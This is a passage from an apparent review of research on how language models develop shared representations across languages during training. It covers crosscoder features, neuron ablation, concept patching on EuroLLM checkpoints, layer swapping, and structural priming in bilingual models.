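| Relative pronouns, in five languages | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
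| Proper names, in six languages | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

In Pythia, detectors for particular word endings became less important while features for whole classes of words became more important, even after accuracy had levelled off. OLMo changed similarly over a longer period. Sharing between languages in BLOOM may be one case of a broader shift from specific to general features, which also happens in a model trained almost entirely on English.

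The relative-pronoun feature responds to words such as "who", "that", "que" and their Arabic counterpart. A separate crosscoder for BLOOM at 550 million and 6 billion tokens contains a feature with nearly the same description. Its RelIE is 1.00 for the later checkpoint, which means it had no measurable effect at the earlier one. If the two crosscoders found the same feature, BLOOM began to use it during the first 2% of training, and the feature then kept a steady share until the end.

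For relative pronouns, a shared detector seems to have formed alongside the English-only one without replacing it. A feature for the English word "that" already had an effect at 550 million training tokens, and an English-only detector for the word was still in use at 341 billion. This doesn't quite fit Bayazit and colleagues' description of single-language features merging into shared ones.

A crosscoder also can't show a single feature spreading from one language to others. It computes one activation from all the checkpoints together, so a feature has the same list of languages at every checkpoint. The "boss" feature affected agreement at 6 billion tokens, but this doesn't show that the model already treated "chef" and "jefe" alike.

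To measure sharing more broadly, the team listed the ten features with the largest effect on agreement in each of six languages and counted how many features the lists shared. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared a moderate number after 6 billion training tokens, slightly fewer after 55 billion and considerably more after 341 billion. Accuracy was about the same at the last two checkpoints, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the increase between them. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features.

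Bayazit and colleagues attribute the late rise to shared script and similar grammar, but their own annotations give reason to doubt this. At least seven features that matter mainly at the last checkpoint appear in both the English and the French lists. Two of these detect punctuation or brackets, and the annotators found no linguistic role for the other five. English and French may well share grammar through features that people can't easily name, but the features named so far don't show it. For Hindi, the researchers say that most of the overlap comes from punctuation and brackets. All 16 Hindi features they could interpret responded only to Hindi, and most marked grammatical details such as tense or possession. Hindi made up about 2% of BLOOM's data and French about 15%, so the amount of text may matter as much as the grammar.

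### Do shared neurons do the same work?

A neuron may be active in two languages but matter in only one, or do different things in each. The table therefore separates results based on ablation from those that aren't.

| Result | Study | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in grammar goes with transfer | Wang and colleagues | Correlation |
| Translations produce more similar activations later in training | Zeng and colleagues | Similarity |
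| Some neurons serve mainly one language | Zeng and colleagues | Ablation, finished model only |
| Languages share a sixth of their concept experts | Riemenschneider and Frank | Overlap count |
| Spanish concept neurons lead to English text | Riemenschneider and Frank | Neurons fixed at chosen values, at several checkpoints |
| Languages share agreement features in BLOOM | Bayazit and colleagues | Estimated effect of ablation |
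| Agreement features change in Pythia and OLMo | Bayazit and colleagues | Estimated effect, checked by ablation |

Zeng and colleagues ablated the neurons they had classified as belonging to one language and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Removing the Indonesian neurons raised perplexity about 16-fold in Indonesian and by 3% to 6% in the other eight languages. They conclude that removing one language's neurons leaves the others almost unaffected, but Arabic is an exception. Removing its neurons raised perplexity by 309% in Arabic, 109% in Hindi and at least 47% in every other language, whereas removing a slightly larger number of random neurons raised it by only 10% to 13%. Many of the "Arabic" neurons therefore also helped the model predict other languages, which their activations had not shown.

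Bayazit and colleagues came closer to testing whether a feature serves several languages, because they estimated its effect separately in each one. Ablating thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so they used gradients, which show how m responds to small changes in a feature. They compared the estimates with real ablations of the ten most important features for each English task. The rank correlation between RelIE and the ablation results averaged 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. They report no such check for BLOOM, so the multilingual results depend on the estimates being as accurate there.

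The crosscoder can introduce errors. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model with its chat version using the same type of penalty. Most of the features that seemed unique to the chat model also existed in the base model in some form. The penalty can shrink a feature's direction to zero where the feature is weak but present, or the crosscoder can rebuild the same information from other features. RelIE has the same problem, since a feature with no direction at a checkpoint has no effect there either. Minder's team largely avoided the problem with a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. Repeating the BLOOM analysis with that method would show how many features really appear late.

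Dates based on a model's output may also be too late. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, took an internal vector from Pythia-1B at step 1,000, after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The vector favoured "is" when combined with that checkpoint's output weights, but "are" when combined with the finished model's, so it already held the information needed for the correct verb before the model could express it. Pythia's output weights reorganised between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. This falls between the first two Pythia checkpoints in the table of features, so some features may have gained importance there because the output step had improved. If BLOOM develops at a similar pace, the same doubt applies to the date of its relative-pronoun feature.

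Two newer studies intervened directly on overlapping neurons. In Llama-3.2 models, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) replaced these neurons' activations in Hindi with their averages from English, and vice versa. This had a mild effect, whereas doing the same to neurons tied to the native script badly damaged the text. Shuffling the overlapping neurons' activations, however, produced Hindi words in mixed scripts and sudden switches to English. Together, these results suggest that the overlapping neurons matter and that their average values from either language are usable in the other.

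*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) primed models with one language before testing grammar in another. Some grammar neurons were active both with and without priming. Switching these off lowered accuracy more than switching off random neurons or neurons active only after priming.

None of the four checkpoint studies ablated shared neurons at successive stages of BLOOM's training and compared the damage in each language. If the languages come to depend on the same neurons, ablating the neurons identified in Spanish should do little harm to English at step 10,000 and much more at step 100,000. BLOOM-560M is small enough that this experiment would take little compute.

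## When does a model begin to translate through meanings shared between languages?

A model can translate Estonian into French by a route that works only for those two languages, even if it shares neurons between them. It can also turn the Estonian word into a representation of its meaning that all its languages share, and then find the French word for that meaning. Both routes can give the same answer, so translation scores don't distinguish them. Researchers use a method called concept patching to tell the routes apart, and have applied it to checkpoints to find out when the route through shared meanings appears.

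### Concept patching

Dumas and colleagues' experiment with "book" and "lemon" showed that Llama-2 determines the output language before the concept. A model with a separate mechanism for each pair of languages could do the same, so they developed concept patching to test whether models translate through shared meanings.

Körner and colleagues illustrate the method with the words for mill and skirt. The researcher gives the model five Spanish words with their English translations, followed by "molino", Spanish for mill, and records the model's internal vectors at the last token of "molino", from a chosen layer up to the final one. The researcher does the same with a prompt that asks for the Russian translation of the Polish word for mill, then averages the two sets of vectors layer by layer. Next, the researcher gives the model five Estonian words with French translations, followed by "seelik",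 Estonian for skirt, which translates to "jupe". The researcher overwrites the vectors at the last token of "seelik" with the averages for mill. If the model then answers "moulin", French for mill, the patch has changed the concept without changing the output language.

This is causal evidence because the researcher changes only the internal vectors and the answer changes. The Estonian–French prompt doesn't mention a mill, so the meaning "mill" must come from the patch. The other two prompts contain no French, so the choice of French must come from the Estonian–French prompt.

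The averaging is what separates the two routes. A patch from a single Spanish prompt could work even in a model without shared meanings, since the model might simply translate from Spanish to French. Suppose instead that the vector for a word is the sum of a part *c*, which stands for the concept, and a part ℓᵢ, which stands for the input language *i*. The average over *k* languages is then:

(1/*k*) Σᵢ (*c* + ℓᵢ) = *c* + (1/*k*) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

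The concept keeps its full strength, while the language-specific parts mix together. If the model had an unrelated vector for "mill" in each language, each vector would keep only 1/*k* of its strength, and a mechanism specific to one language should work badly on the mixture.

Dumas and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They averaged the model's representations of each concept over five prompts with different input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and patched the result into a prompt that asked for a translation from French to Chinese. The correct Chinese word for the patched concept was more probable than with a patch from a single German–Italian prompt. Averaging over five different German–Italian prompts did not help, so the improvement came from mixing languages rather than from reducing noise. Five other models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters,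 showed the same improvement.

Llama-2 could also write a dictionary definition of a concept from the averaged vectors. These definitions were about as close to real ones as those it wrote when given the word itself. But Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts that are easy to picture, not words that are hard to translate, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods).

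Concept patching can show that languages share a representation, but not that the representation is neutral between them, because a model that turned every word into something close to English would also pass these tests.

### Patching EuroLLM during training

Körner and colleagues applied the method to their 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. They took nouns from Multi-SimLex, a set of words with human translations in 13 languages, and formed 256 pairs of concepts, such as mill and skirt. The target prompts had nine input languages and three output languages (English, Chinese and Russian). The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched, not just its first token.

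They compared ordinary translation with three kinds of patch.

| Source of the patch | Reason for including it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many pairs of other languages, without English (42 pairs when the target prompt is French–English) | Tests for shared meaning | As accurate as ordinary translation, or more so, for most language pairs |
| A prompt that asks the model to copy an English word | Control, since English should have the best-formed representations | Best at first when the output is English, but no better than the mixed patch when it is Chinese or Russian |
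| A prompt in the same two languages as the target prompt | Shows what patching does when only the concept differs | As accurate as ordinary translation or less so, especially for languages with little training text |

The mixed patch was never far behind the English copying patch. If each language had started with its own representations and these had slowly merged, the English patch should have worked well long before the mixed one. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared representations arise early and that separate ones don't precede them by much.

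However, the first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, so any earlier merging can't be observed. The evidence is also weak at the first two checkpoints, where many of the wrong answers were gibberish or plainly unrelated words, because a patch doing as well as ordinary translation means little when the model can barely translate.

By its first checkpoint, EuroLLM had also been trained on about 4 billion tokens of translations. *EuroLLM* (Martins, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports that translations to or from English made up a fifth of the text in each language other than English, which works out to about 9% of the whole mixture. The shared representations could have come from these translations.

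Apertus 8B is a better test of whether translation datasets are necessary, since its developers added none until 13.5 trillion tokens into training. Körner and colleagues found that the mixed patch worked at the first available Apertus checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, and hardly improved afterwards. They tested only English as the output language. The mixed patch also worked in the English-centred Olmo 2 7B, though less well. In Olmo 2 it improved during training, and the English copying patch was generally stronger.

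### Does a language's share of the data matter?

Körner and colleagues report that how well a language connects to the shared representations depends on how much of the training data is in that language. Patching improved on ordinary translation most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian. In the first 90% of training, English made up half of EuroLLM's data, Chinese 3% to 4% and Russian 2% to 3%.

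With only three output languages, it's hard to separate the effect of the amount of text from that of other differences between the languages. Russian nouns have many case endings, and an answer with the wrong ending counted as an error. Native speakers examined the errors and found that a larger share in Russian than in the other two languages were right except for one point of grammar. Some of the difference between Russian and Chinese may therefore come from the scoring.

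The input language mattered much less under patching than in ordinary translation. This would be expected if the early layers convert words into a shared form, because the patch replaces that form. But the model had not been trained on Swahili, and its patched answers for Swahili–English prompts varied much more between checkpoints than those for other pairs. So some information from the original prompt evidently still reached the output, which would also explain why a patch from the same two languages could lower accuracy.

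Word frequency also mattered. When the output was English, the model usually got the most common words right early in training and rarely lost them again, while it almost never got some of the rarest right. For the rarest words in French and Spanish, patching made the answers worse. An average across languages is useful only if the model represents the concept similarly in each, and it may not yet do so for rare words.

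### What the patch changes besides translation

A patched answer can score higher than an ordinary one without showing a better grasp of the word. One native speaker for each output language labelled the answers, covering all 256 concepts in English and Chinese and 111 in Russian. The labels distinguished synonyms, broader terms ("drink" for "liquor"), related terms ("dress" for "skirt") and unrelated words. On a shared sample of English answers, the three annotators agreed fairly well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

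The annotators found two reasons for misleading gains. The first is that the patch can change which sense of an ambiguous word the model translates. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch the model answered "avocado", which is correct, but the dataset expected "attorney". Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging over them removes the avocado sense, and the patched model gave the expected answer. The patch similarly changed the translation of the Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow", both of which are correct.

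The other reason is copying. The unpatched model left the French "tour" as "tour", which is also an English word, while the patched model wrote "tower". The unpatched model may already have been able to translate "tour" but copied it instead. The prompts probably encouraged this. In the two French–English prompts that Körner and colleagues print, three of the five solved examples have the same spelling in both languages, such as "animal" and "cage", so a model that picks up patterns from examples may copy the next word too.

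These cases weaken the claim that patching improves translation, but are compatible with a shared representation. To write "tower", the model had to produce an English word for a meaning taken from other languages. Most answers that missed the expected word were also partly right, and the share of unrelated answers held steady or fell during training. The patches evidently carried much of the intended meaning even when the model couldn't produce the exact word.

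### Did multi-way translations help at the end?

EuroLLM's ordinary translations improved in the last 10% of training, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues suggest that the cause was multi-way parallel data, which aligns the same text in several languages instead of pairing each language only with English. They conclude that relatively small amounts of such data could help languages with little text.

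But several other things changed at the same point in training, as Martins and colleagues describe.

| | First 90% of training | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (in the version with a stable phase) | Constant after the warm-up | Falls steadily to a tenth of its peak |
| English | 50% | 32.5% |
| Other languages, including translations | 45% | 60.5% |
| Code and mathematics | 5% | 7% |
| Web text | 77% | 46.6% |
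| High-quality text, such as Wikipedia and books | 9% | 34.4% |
| Translations | About 9%, as sentences paired with English | About 12%, with whole documents added |

Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian were among the languages that received the share taken from English, so their scores may have risen because of more text in those languages, better text, a lower learning rate or the new translations. It is also unclear how far the new translations were multi-way. Martins and colleagues describe them as document-level data from Europarl and ParaDocs. Europarl contains the same debates in many languages, but the paper doesn't mention pairing, say, Finnish directly with Estonian.

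The learning rate is slightly uncertain because the developers trained the 1.7B model twice, once with the schedule in the table and once with a cosine schedule, and don't state which version they released. Under a cosine schedule, the rate would have been falling long before the data changed, so the learning rate would be a weaker explanation for a sudden improvement. The schedule in the table is more likely, because it scored better on every test and *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes a further decay to zero as a new phase that the 1.7B model lacked.

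The 9-billion-parameter model used the same data mixture as the 1.7B model in its first two phases. Its average scores across 11 languages on tests of science, common sense and general knowledge also rose notably when the second phase began. None of those tests measures translation, so at least part of the improvement in that phase extended beyond translation.

The developers compared three data mixtures for the second phase by training the 1.7B model on 80 billion tokens of each. The mixtures differed in their shares of English and of code and mathematics, so the comparison can't show what the translations contributed. Someone could test this by running the final phase twice from EuroLLM's last checkpoint before the change, with and without the new translation documents. Until then, the case for multi-way data is based on timing, and at least three other things changed at the same time.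 *EuroLLM-22B* has the same problem, since its developers also added translated documents as the learning rate began to fall.

### A model saved 200 times

EuroLLM's checkpoints start too late to show a shared representation forming. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner and colleagues studied how one forms, using the much more closely spaced checkpoints of their nine-language model.

This study tested each checkpoint on 100 concepts in all 72 combinations of input and output language, or 7,200 word pairs. Unlike the EuroLLM study, it included verbs, adjectives and adverbs as well as nouns, and accepted several translations of each word. The solved examples in the prompts used words that are spelled differently in every language, to encourage the model to translate rather than copy. In 4.4% of the word pairs, copying the input word gives a correct answer, as with "ala", which means "wing"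 in both Spanish and Italian. In another 18.5%, the two words share some tokens, and in the remaining 77.1% they share none.

| Training tokens | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | Copying a word from the solved examples peaked at 33.6% of answers |
| 7.5 billion | Copying the word it was supposed to translate became the more common error |
| 9.5 billion | Repeated words correctly 94.1% of the time when asked to, and passed 90% on grammar tests in six European languages |
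| About 11 billion | First translated words that share no tokens with their translations |
| 37 billion (end of training) | Translated 32.1% of all word pairs correctly |

Between about 7 and 15 billion tokens, copying of either kind accounted for up to 56.3% of answers. The model could also copy part of a word. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, it produced "irréparable", which starts with the same token, "irr", but means something else. Such errors became less common after 11 billion tokens, as the model began to translate words it could not have copied.

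The date of 11 billion tokens marks only the first correct translations. The model translated 57.8% of the word pairs correctly at some checkpoint, but it got more than two-fifths of those wrong at the end of training. With 200 checkpoints, a model has many chances to get a word right by luck. A stricter criterion, such as five correct checkpoints in a row, would give a later date.

Körner's team counted how often each word appeared in the training text, how often its translation appeared, and how often the two appeared within 150 characters of each other. Together, these counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in when the nine-language model first translated a word pair correctly. Qorib and colleagues had found that a model is more likely to translate a word if the word appeared near its translation in training. In the nine-language model, such appearances evidently did not determine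 when the model learned a word, at least among the words it did learn.

From about the same point, the model translated into English better than from English. English was half of the training text, so the model had much more training in producing English words. The EuroLLM study likewise found the largest gains from patching when the output was English. A model may represent a word's meaning long before it can reliably express it in every language.

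### Finding the weights that copy

To find out which parts of the model do the copying, Körner and colleagues used *ExPLAIND* (2025), a method that divides changes in a model's loss among its weights and training examples. For each training step *s*, group of weights Θ, set of training texts *X* and set of answers *B*, it computes an influence:

Ψ(*s*, Θ, *X*, *B*) = Σ φ(*s*, θ, *x*, *y*)

The sum runs over every weight θ in Θ, every text *x* in *X* and every answer *y* in *B*. The score φ is how much training on the text *x* changes the loss on *y* through the weight θ. A negative total means that training on *X* makes the answers in *B* more likely through its effect on these weights.

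For each difficult word, the team compared the influence on copying it with the influence on translating it:

*D* = Ψ(*s*, Θ, *X*, *B*copy) − Ψ(*s*, Θ, *X*, *B*translate)

For *X*, the researchers wrote short sentences containing the test words, had several programs translate them and placed the translations one after another. They then calculated how training on this text would change the model's weights. Training favours copying where *D* is negative and translation where it is positive.

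A full calculation would take too much computing, so the researchers used one update in 500 and, in most experiments, a fifth of the training data. To check the method, they added up all the scores for a sample of 200 answers at 50 checkpoints. The totals differed from the real changes in loss by less than 1% on average, so the arithmetic works, but the scores don't show how the model would behave with different weights.

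Before 11 billion training tokens, the attention weights that determine what information moves between positions favoured copying most strongly in layers 0 to 2. After that, they opposed copying most strongly in layers 6 to 9.

The researchers tested both groups by parameter scaling, which means multiplying selected weights by a constant. Doubling the weights in layers 0 to 2 of the final model almost tripled copying. Halving them cut exact copies from 2,203 to 964. Translation accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, mostly on words for which copying is correct. The opposite effects of doubling and halving are good evidence that these weights help determine whether the model copies.

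The evidence for layers 6 to 9 is weaker. Both doubling and halving the selected weights made the model copy more words from the solved examples. Körner and colleagues infer that these weights mainly control where the model copies from. But since both changes had the same effect, they may simply have disrupted the model, which then fell back on copying as an easier strategy. Scaling random weights in the same layers would help distinguish these explanations.

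### Swapping layers between checkpoints

Parameter scaling shows what a group of weights does at one checkpoint. To find out when each part of the model became able to support translation, the team combined layers from two checkpoints without further training. They divided the 24 layers into a bottom block (layers 0 to 9), a middle block (10 to 15) and a top block (16 to 23). They used the logit lens to choose the boundary between the middle and top blocks. Below that boundary, the test word had similar scores in all nine languages, and above it the scores for the input and output languages were higher than the rest.

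If the middle block handles shared meanings, it should work as soon as it has developed, even early in training, provided that mature layers convert words into and out of the shared form. To test this, the team placed middle blocks from earlier checkpoints between the bottom and top blocks of the final model, and also tried other combinations.

| Blocks from the final model | Blocks from an earlier checkpoint | Translation accuracy |
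|---|---|---|
| Bottom and top | Middle | Better than the unchanged earlier checkpoint from about 10 billion tokens on; 90% of the final model's accuracy at 18.8 billion and 98% at 25 billion |
| Bottom and middle | Top | About the same as the row above in the first half of training, then slightly lower |
| Middle | Bottom and top | No better than the unchanged earlier checkpoint |

The middle block was thus nearly ready halfway through training, although the model as a whole could not yet make full use of it. The hybrid model translated about 29% of the word pairs correctly, which is 90% of the final accuracy of 32.1%.

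The other combinations weaken the case that the middle block has a special role. In the first half of training, an early top block worked about as well as an early middle block, as long as the other two blocks were mature. Replacing only the middle block of an early checkpoint with the final one didn't help, but every combination with the final bottom block did. This suggests that the bottom layers limited the earlier checkpoints. These layers contain the weights that drive copying, so the model may have needed to learn when not to copy before it could use what the higher layers could already do.

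The hybrids' copying errors are consistent with this. The hybrid with the final checkpoint's bottom and middle blocks showed no peak in copying around 11 billion tokens, while the one with the final bottom and top blocks copied even more at that point than the original model. Körner and colleagues conclude that the bottom and middle layers suppress copying together.

Layer swapping can also make a block seem to develop later than it did. Each block has to work with layers from another stage of training, and an early block may fail because it represents the same information in a different form than those layers do. Success at 18.8 billion tokens is therefore more informative than failure at 8 billion.

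### How the two studies fit together

The nine-language model finished training after 37 billion tokens, while EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes after 48 billion. If both models form shared representations after a similar number of tokens, EuroLLM would have formed them before its first checkpoint. That would explain why Körner and colleagues found them so early in EuroLLM but saw them develop in the nine-language model.

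EuroLLM updated its weights about once every 12.6 million tokens, so it had made only about 3,800 updates by its first checkpoint, whereas the nine-language model took some 30,000 to first translate words with no shared tokens. EuroLLM's learning rate was also still warming up, at about 12% of its peak. If the number of updates determined how quickly shared representations form, EuroLLM's should have been far from complete at that checkpoint.

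EuroLLM's early success with patching therefore suggests that the amount of text matters more than the number of updates, though its results at the first two checkpoints are hard to interpret. By 48 billion tokens, it had been trained on nearly 3 billion tokens of French, compared with about 690 million for the nine-language model at 11 billion tokens. But it had been trained on only about 480 million tokens of Estonian. The many translations in its training data may have made up for that.

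The two studies also test different things. Concept patching tests whether the model can use a vector averaged over several languages, while layer swapping tests whether a block of layers can do its part in translation, without examining the vectors. Researchers could connect the two by running concept patching on the nine-language model's public checkpoints with its word list. If the middle block works by handling shared meanings, concept patching should begin to succeed between about 10 and 19 billion training tokens, perhaps before ordinary translation does.

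The evidence so far suggests that shared meanings form very early in a training run of normal length. The nine-language model needed 18.8 billion tokens to form them, which is about half a percent of EuroLLM's training. So much of the later improvement in translation may come from learning to use those meanings, by copying less and finding the right word in each output language.

Both studies test only single words, so they can't show when a model learns to handle word order, idioms or arguments that span several sentences. The nine-language model was also far from fully trained. EuroLLM-1.7B scored 61.1% on the same word list after training on more than 100 times as much text, so the nine-language model's final accuracy is about half of what a model of its size can reach. Its middle block might have kept changing for much longer with more training.

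## What does adding a second language do to a model?

EuroLLM's developers changed several things at once late in training, so that run alone can't show which change improved its translations. Controlled training runs are meant to avoid this problem by varying only one factor between models. If the models' results differ by more than chance, that factor must be responsible. Shao's team used this approach when they removed mixed-language documents. The studies below vary whether a model learns a second language at all, and when.

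No single comparison with an English-only model can isolate the effect of adding a second language. Suppose a model is trained on *E* tokens of English and *S* tokens of another language. An English-only model trained on *E* + *S* tokens has seen more English, while one trained on *E* tokens has had less training overall. Researchers can train both English-only models and check whether a result holds against each. Other differences are easier to deal with. Researchers can match topics by translating the text, and estimate the effect of chance by repeating runs with new seeds. They also need to account for the tokenizer, because one built for two languages may split English words differently from one built for English alone.

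### Grammar that carries over from one language to another

Psychologists use structural priming to test whether bilingual people share grammar between their languages. English speakers can say "the chef gives a hat to the swimmer" or "the chef gives the swimmer a hat", and Dutch has the same two patterns. Dutch-English bilinguals who have just heard one pattern in Dutch are more likely to use the same pattern in English.

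The test works on a language model without access to its internal states. The researcher gives the model a Dutch sentence (the prime), such as "De kok toont een hoed aan de bokser" (the cook shows a hat to the boxer), and then measures how strongly it favours the English sentence with "to" (the target):

*P*ₙ(to | prime) = *P*(to | prime) / [*P*(to | prime) + *P*(other | prime)]

Here "other" is the English sentence without "to". The researcher repeats this after the other Dutch pattern, "De kok toont de bokser een hoed". The two primes have the same meaning, so if *P*ₙ is higher after the matching prime, the Dutch pattern must have influenced the English one.

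*Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) was the first paper to report this effect between languages in Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. But the effect was weaker for some languages, which also had less training data. Arnett, Chang and colleagues therefore trained 16 small models with equal amounts of text available in each language, in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025). These B-GPT models have 124 million parameters and pair English with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek, in both orders.

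The team trained each model on its first language alone for 64,000 steps. For the next 64,000, they trained half of the models only on the second language (the sequential condition) and half on an even mix of the two. They call the mixed condition "simultaneous", although those models also started with only one language. They saved 47 checkpoints per model, 20 of them in the first 200 steps after introducing the second language, and published the models under the Apache 2.0 licence. The 16 runs took about 512 hours in total on one A6000 processor.

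The number of tokens these steps represent is unclear. The paper's settings work out to about 2.1 billion training tokens per model, but the Hugging Face card for one of the models, *B-GPT_en_pl_sequential*, lists 12 billion.

In the simultaneous English–Dutch model, priming was absent before Dutch was introduced and stable as early as 600 steps (4.9 million Dutch tokens) afterwards. Körner's nine-language model needed about 690 million tokens in each language before it translated words that share no tokens. Priming is an easier test, since it requires only a shift in probability, and the B-GPT model had already learned English grammar. Still, the priming result suggests that a model can very quickly connect a new language to grammar it already has.

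Priming was more reliable when English was the target than when it was the prime. In the simultaneous models, it was significant in every experiment with English as the target. With English as the prime, it was significant for Dutch sentences about giving and for Greek passives, but not for Dutch possessives or Spanish passives.

Experiments with people show a similar asymmetry, which psychologists have usually attributed to a first language priming a second more strongly than the reverse. But English is the second language of most participants, so these experiments can't separate the order of learning from something particular to English. In the B-GPT models, the advantage for English remained when English was the first language. Arnett and colleagues suggest that word order matters more in English than in Polish or Greek, where word endings show who did what to whom.

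The team acknowledges that stray English in the other languages' training data could also explain the asymmetry. The Dutch–English model got better at predicting English while it was supposed to be training only on Dutch. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* reduced this problem by filtering out sentences that mixed languages, discarding about 48 million to collect 64 million Indonesian sentences. It also found priming in both directions, but the effect was weaker when the target was the model's dominant language. The main B-GPT comparisons always prime from the first language to the second, so dominance is unlikely to explain the advantage for English there.

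The sequential models' ability to predict their first language collapsed after the switch. But all the Dutch and Spanish models still showed priming at the end of training, as did the model that learned English and then Polish. Some shared grammar can evidently outlast the ability to predict the language it came from. Arnett and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to similarity with English, but four languages are too few to say which kind of similarity matters. Greek, for example, differs from English both in its alphabet and in marking the passive on the verb.

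Salhan, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *Beetle*, point out that the B-GPT release lacks matched single-language models and closely spaced checkpoints from early training. They trained 285 bilingual models covering 21 first languages, plus 45 single-language models, and published about 30 checkpoints of each. The checkpoints are spaced logarithmically, and the spacing restarts whenever the language mix enters a new phase. Dutch possessives primed English ones in nine of the ten models tested, and the tenth narrowly missed significance. But English is the second language in every bilingual model, so the suite can't show whether the asymmetry depends on the order of learning.

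### English inside a bilingual model

Priming shows that a model can use the grammar of its first language in its second. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked whether a second language also changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, all with the same design, tokenizer and training method. Each bilingual model learned English with Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

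The researchers measured where each of 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" lies between "white" and "red". For each contrast, they took the direction *û* from one word's vector to the other's. A concept with vector *x* has the position ⟨*x*, *û*⟩, the dot product of the two. The disagreement between models A and B is the average difference in position over all concepts *w*:

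*D* = (1/1,000) Σ |⟨*x*ᴬ, *û*ᴬ⟩ − ⟨*x*ᴮ, *û*ᴮ⟩|

The team compared each bilingual model, trained for 1,500 steps in each language, with an English-only model trained for 1,500 or 3,000 steps. Even two English-only models disagree if they start from different seeds, so the team subtracted the average disagreement between such models. The remainder is the excess disagreement associated with the second language. The team also repeated each comparison with English documents that the two models did not share.

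| What the two models have in common | English documents | Disagreement between English-only models (standard deviation) | Median excess for bilingual models | Excess as a share of that disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English steps (1,500) | Shared | 2.26 (0.18) | 0.16 | 7% |
| English steps (1,500) | Separate | 2.26 (0.18) | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total steps (3,000) | Shared | 3.20 (0.30) | 0.53 | 17% |
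| Total steps (3,000) | Separate | 3.20 (0.30) | 0.32 | 10% |

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons (eight languages in four settings). It appeared by the first checkpoint, at step 500. On average it was small at the input, largest in the middle layers and smaller again near the output. The studies of finished models also found the most sharing between languages in the middle layers.

But the excess is small. When the models have seen equal amounts of English, it is about as large as the standard deviation among English-only pairs, calculated from only three pairs at each training length. The team trained each bilingual condition with one seed, so chance could account for some of the differences between languages.

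The excess may also come partly from longer training. Disagreement between English-only models grew from 2.26 to 3.20 as training doubled. In the equal-English comparisons, the bilingual model had trained for 3,000 steps and its partner for 1,500, but both models in each baseline pair had trained for 1,500. Comparing an English-only model at 1,500 steps with another at 3,000 would show how much of the excess could come from training length. In the equal-total comparisons, the bilingual model had half as much English, which could also increase disagreement. Mukherjee's team shows that neither difference alone can explain all four results, but longer training could contribute to the equal-English results and less English to the equal-total results.

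The changes do not seem specifically cultural either. Many of the main concepts concerned food, religion or family, but 100 ordinary physical terms, including body parts, shifted at least as much (an average excess of 0.48, against 0.39 for the main concepts). Mukherjee and colleagues accept that this points to a general change in representation.

Researchers often compare two models by aligning their vectors first, since separately trained models use different coordinate systems. Mukherjee's team took 3,000 common English words and found the rotation *W* that brought one model's vectors (*X*ᴬ) closest to the other's (*X*ᴮ), by minimising ‖*X*ᴬ*W* − *X*ᴮ‖. They present the excess as a difference that survives this alignment. However, a rotation can't affect their measure. It turns the concept and the contrast together, so the position stays the same:

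⟨*xW*, *ûW*⟩ = ⟨*x*, *û*⟩

This explains why the average excess was exactly 0.386 whether the rotation was fitted to the input vectors or to later ones, and why using 500 alignment words instead of 3,000 did not change the disagreement. These repetitions therefore add no evidence. An affine transformation, which can also stretch the space, does affect the measure. It matched the common words more closely than the rotation did, but the excess rose to 0.58.

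A close match on common words doesn't show that two models arrange other concepts in the same way. Researchers should compare the models at the layer they want to interpret, test words they didn't use for the alignment, and check whether the models differ more than two runs of the same model with different seeds.

*Double Trouble* did not test whether the internal changes affect what the models write. Other evidence suggests that a first language can have little effect on a model's English output. *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading* (2026) compared the surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is in context, that models with different first languages assigned to each word of 12 English texts. The average correlation between models was 0.95 to 0.96.

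The first language's effect may depend on the form of the input, though. In *Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* (2026), models trained on ordinary spelling differed in English vocabulary at first, but these differences disappeared within 1,000 steps of starting English. For models trained on phonemes (units of sound), the first language had a lasting effect on how well they learned English grammar.

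### Does the first language get worse?

In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) tested whether learning two languages at once makes a model worse at English. BabyLM refers to research that trains models on roughly as many words as a child might hear. The researchers generated 100 million words of English conversations between parents and children, then had commercial models translate them into Spanish, Chinese and Dutch so that they could change the language without changing the subject matter.

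The researchers trained bilingual models on 50 million words of English and 50 million of another language. They compared these with English-only models trained on 50 million words, to match the amount of English, and on 100 million, to match the total. They trained every condition with three random seeds. Including additional experiments, the project took about 400 training runs and 20,000 to 25,000 processor-hours.

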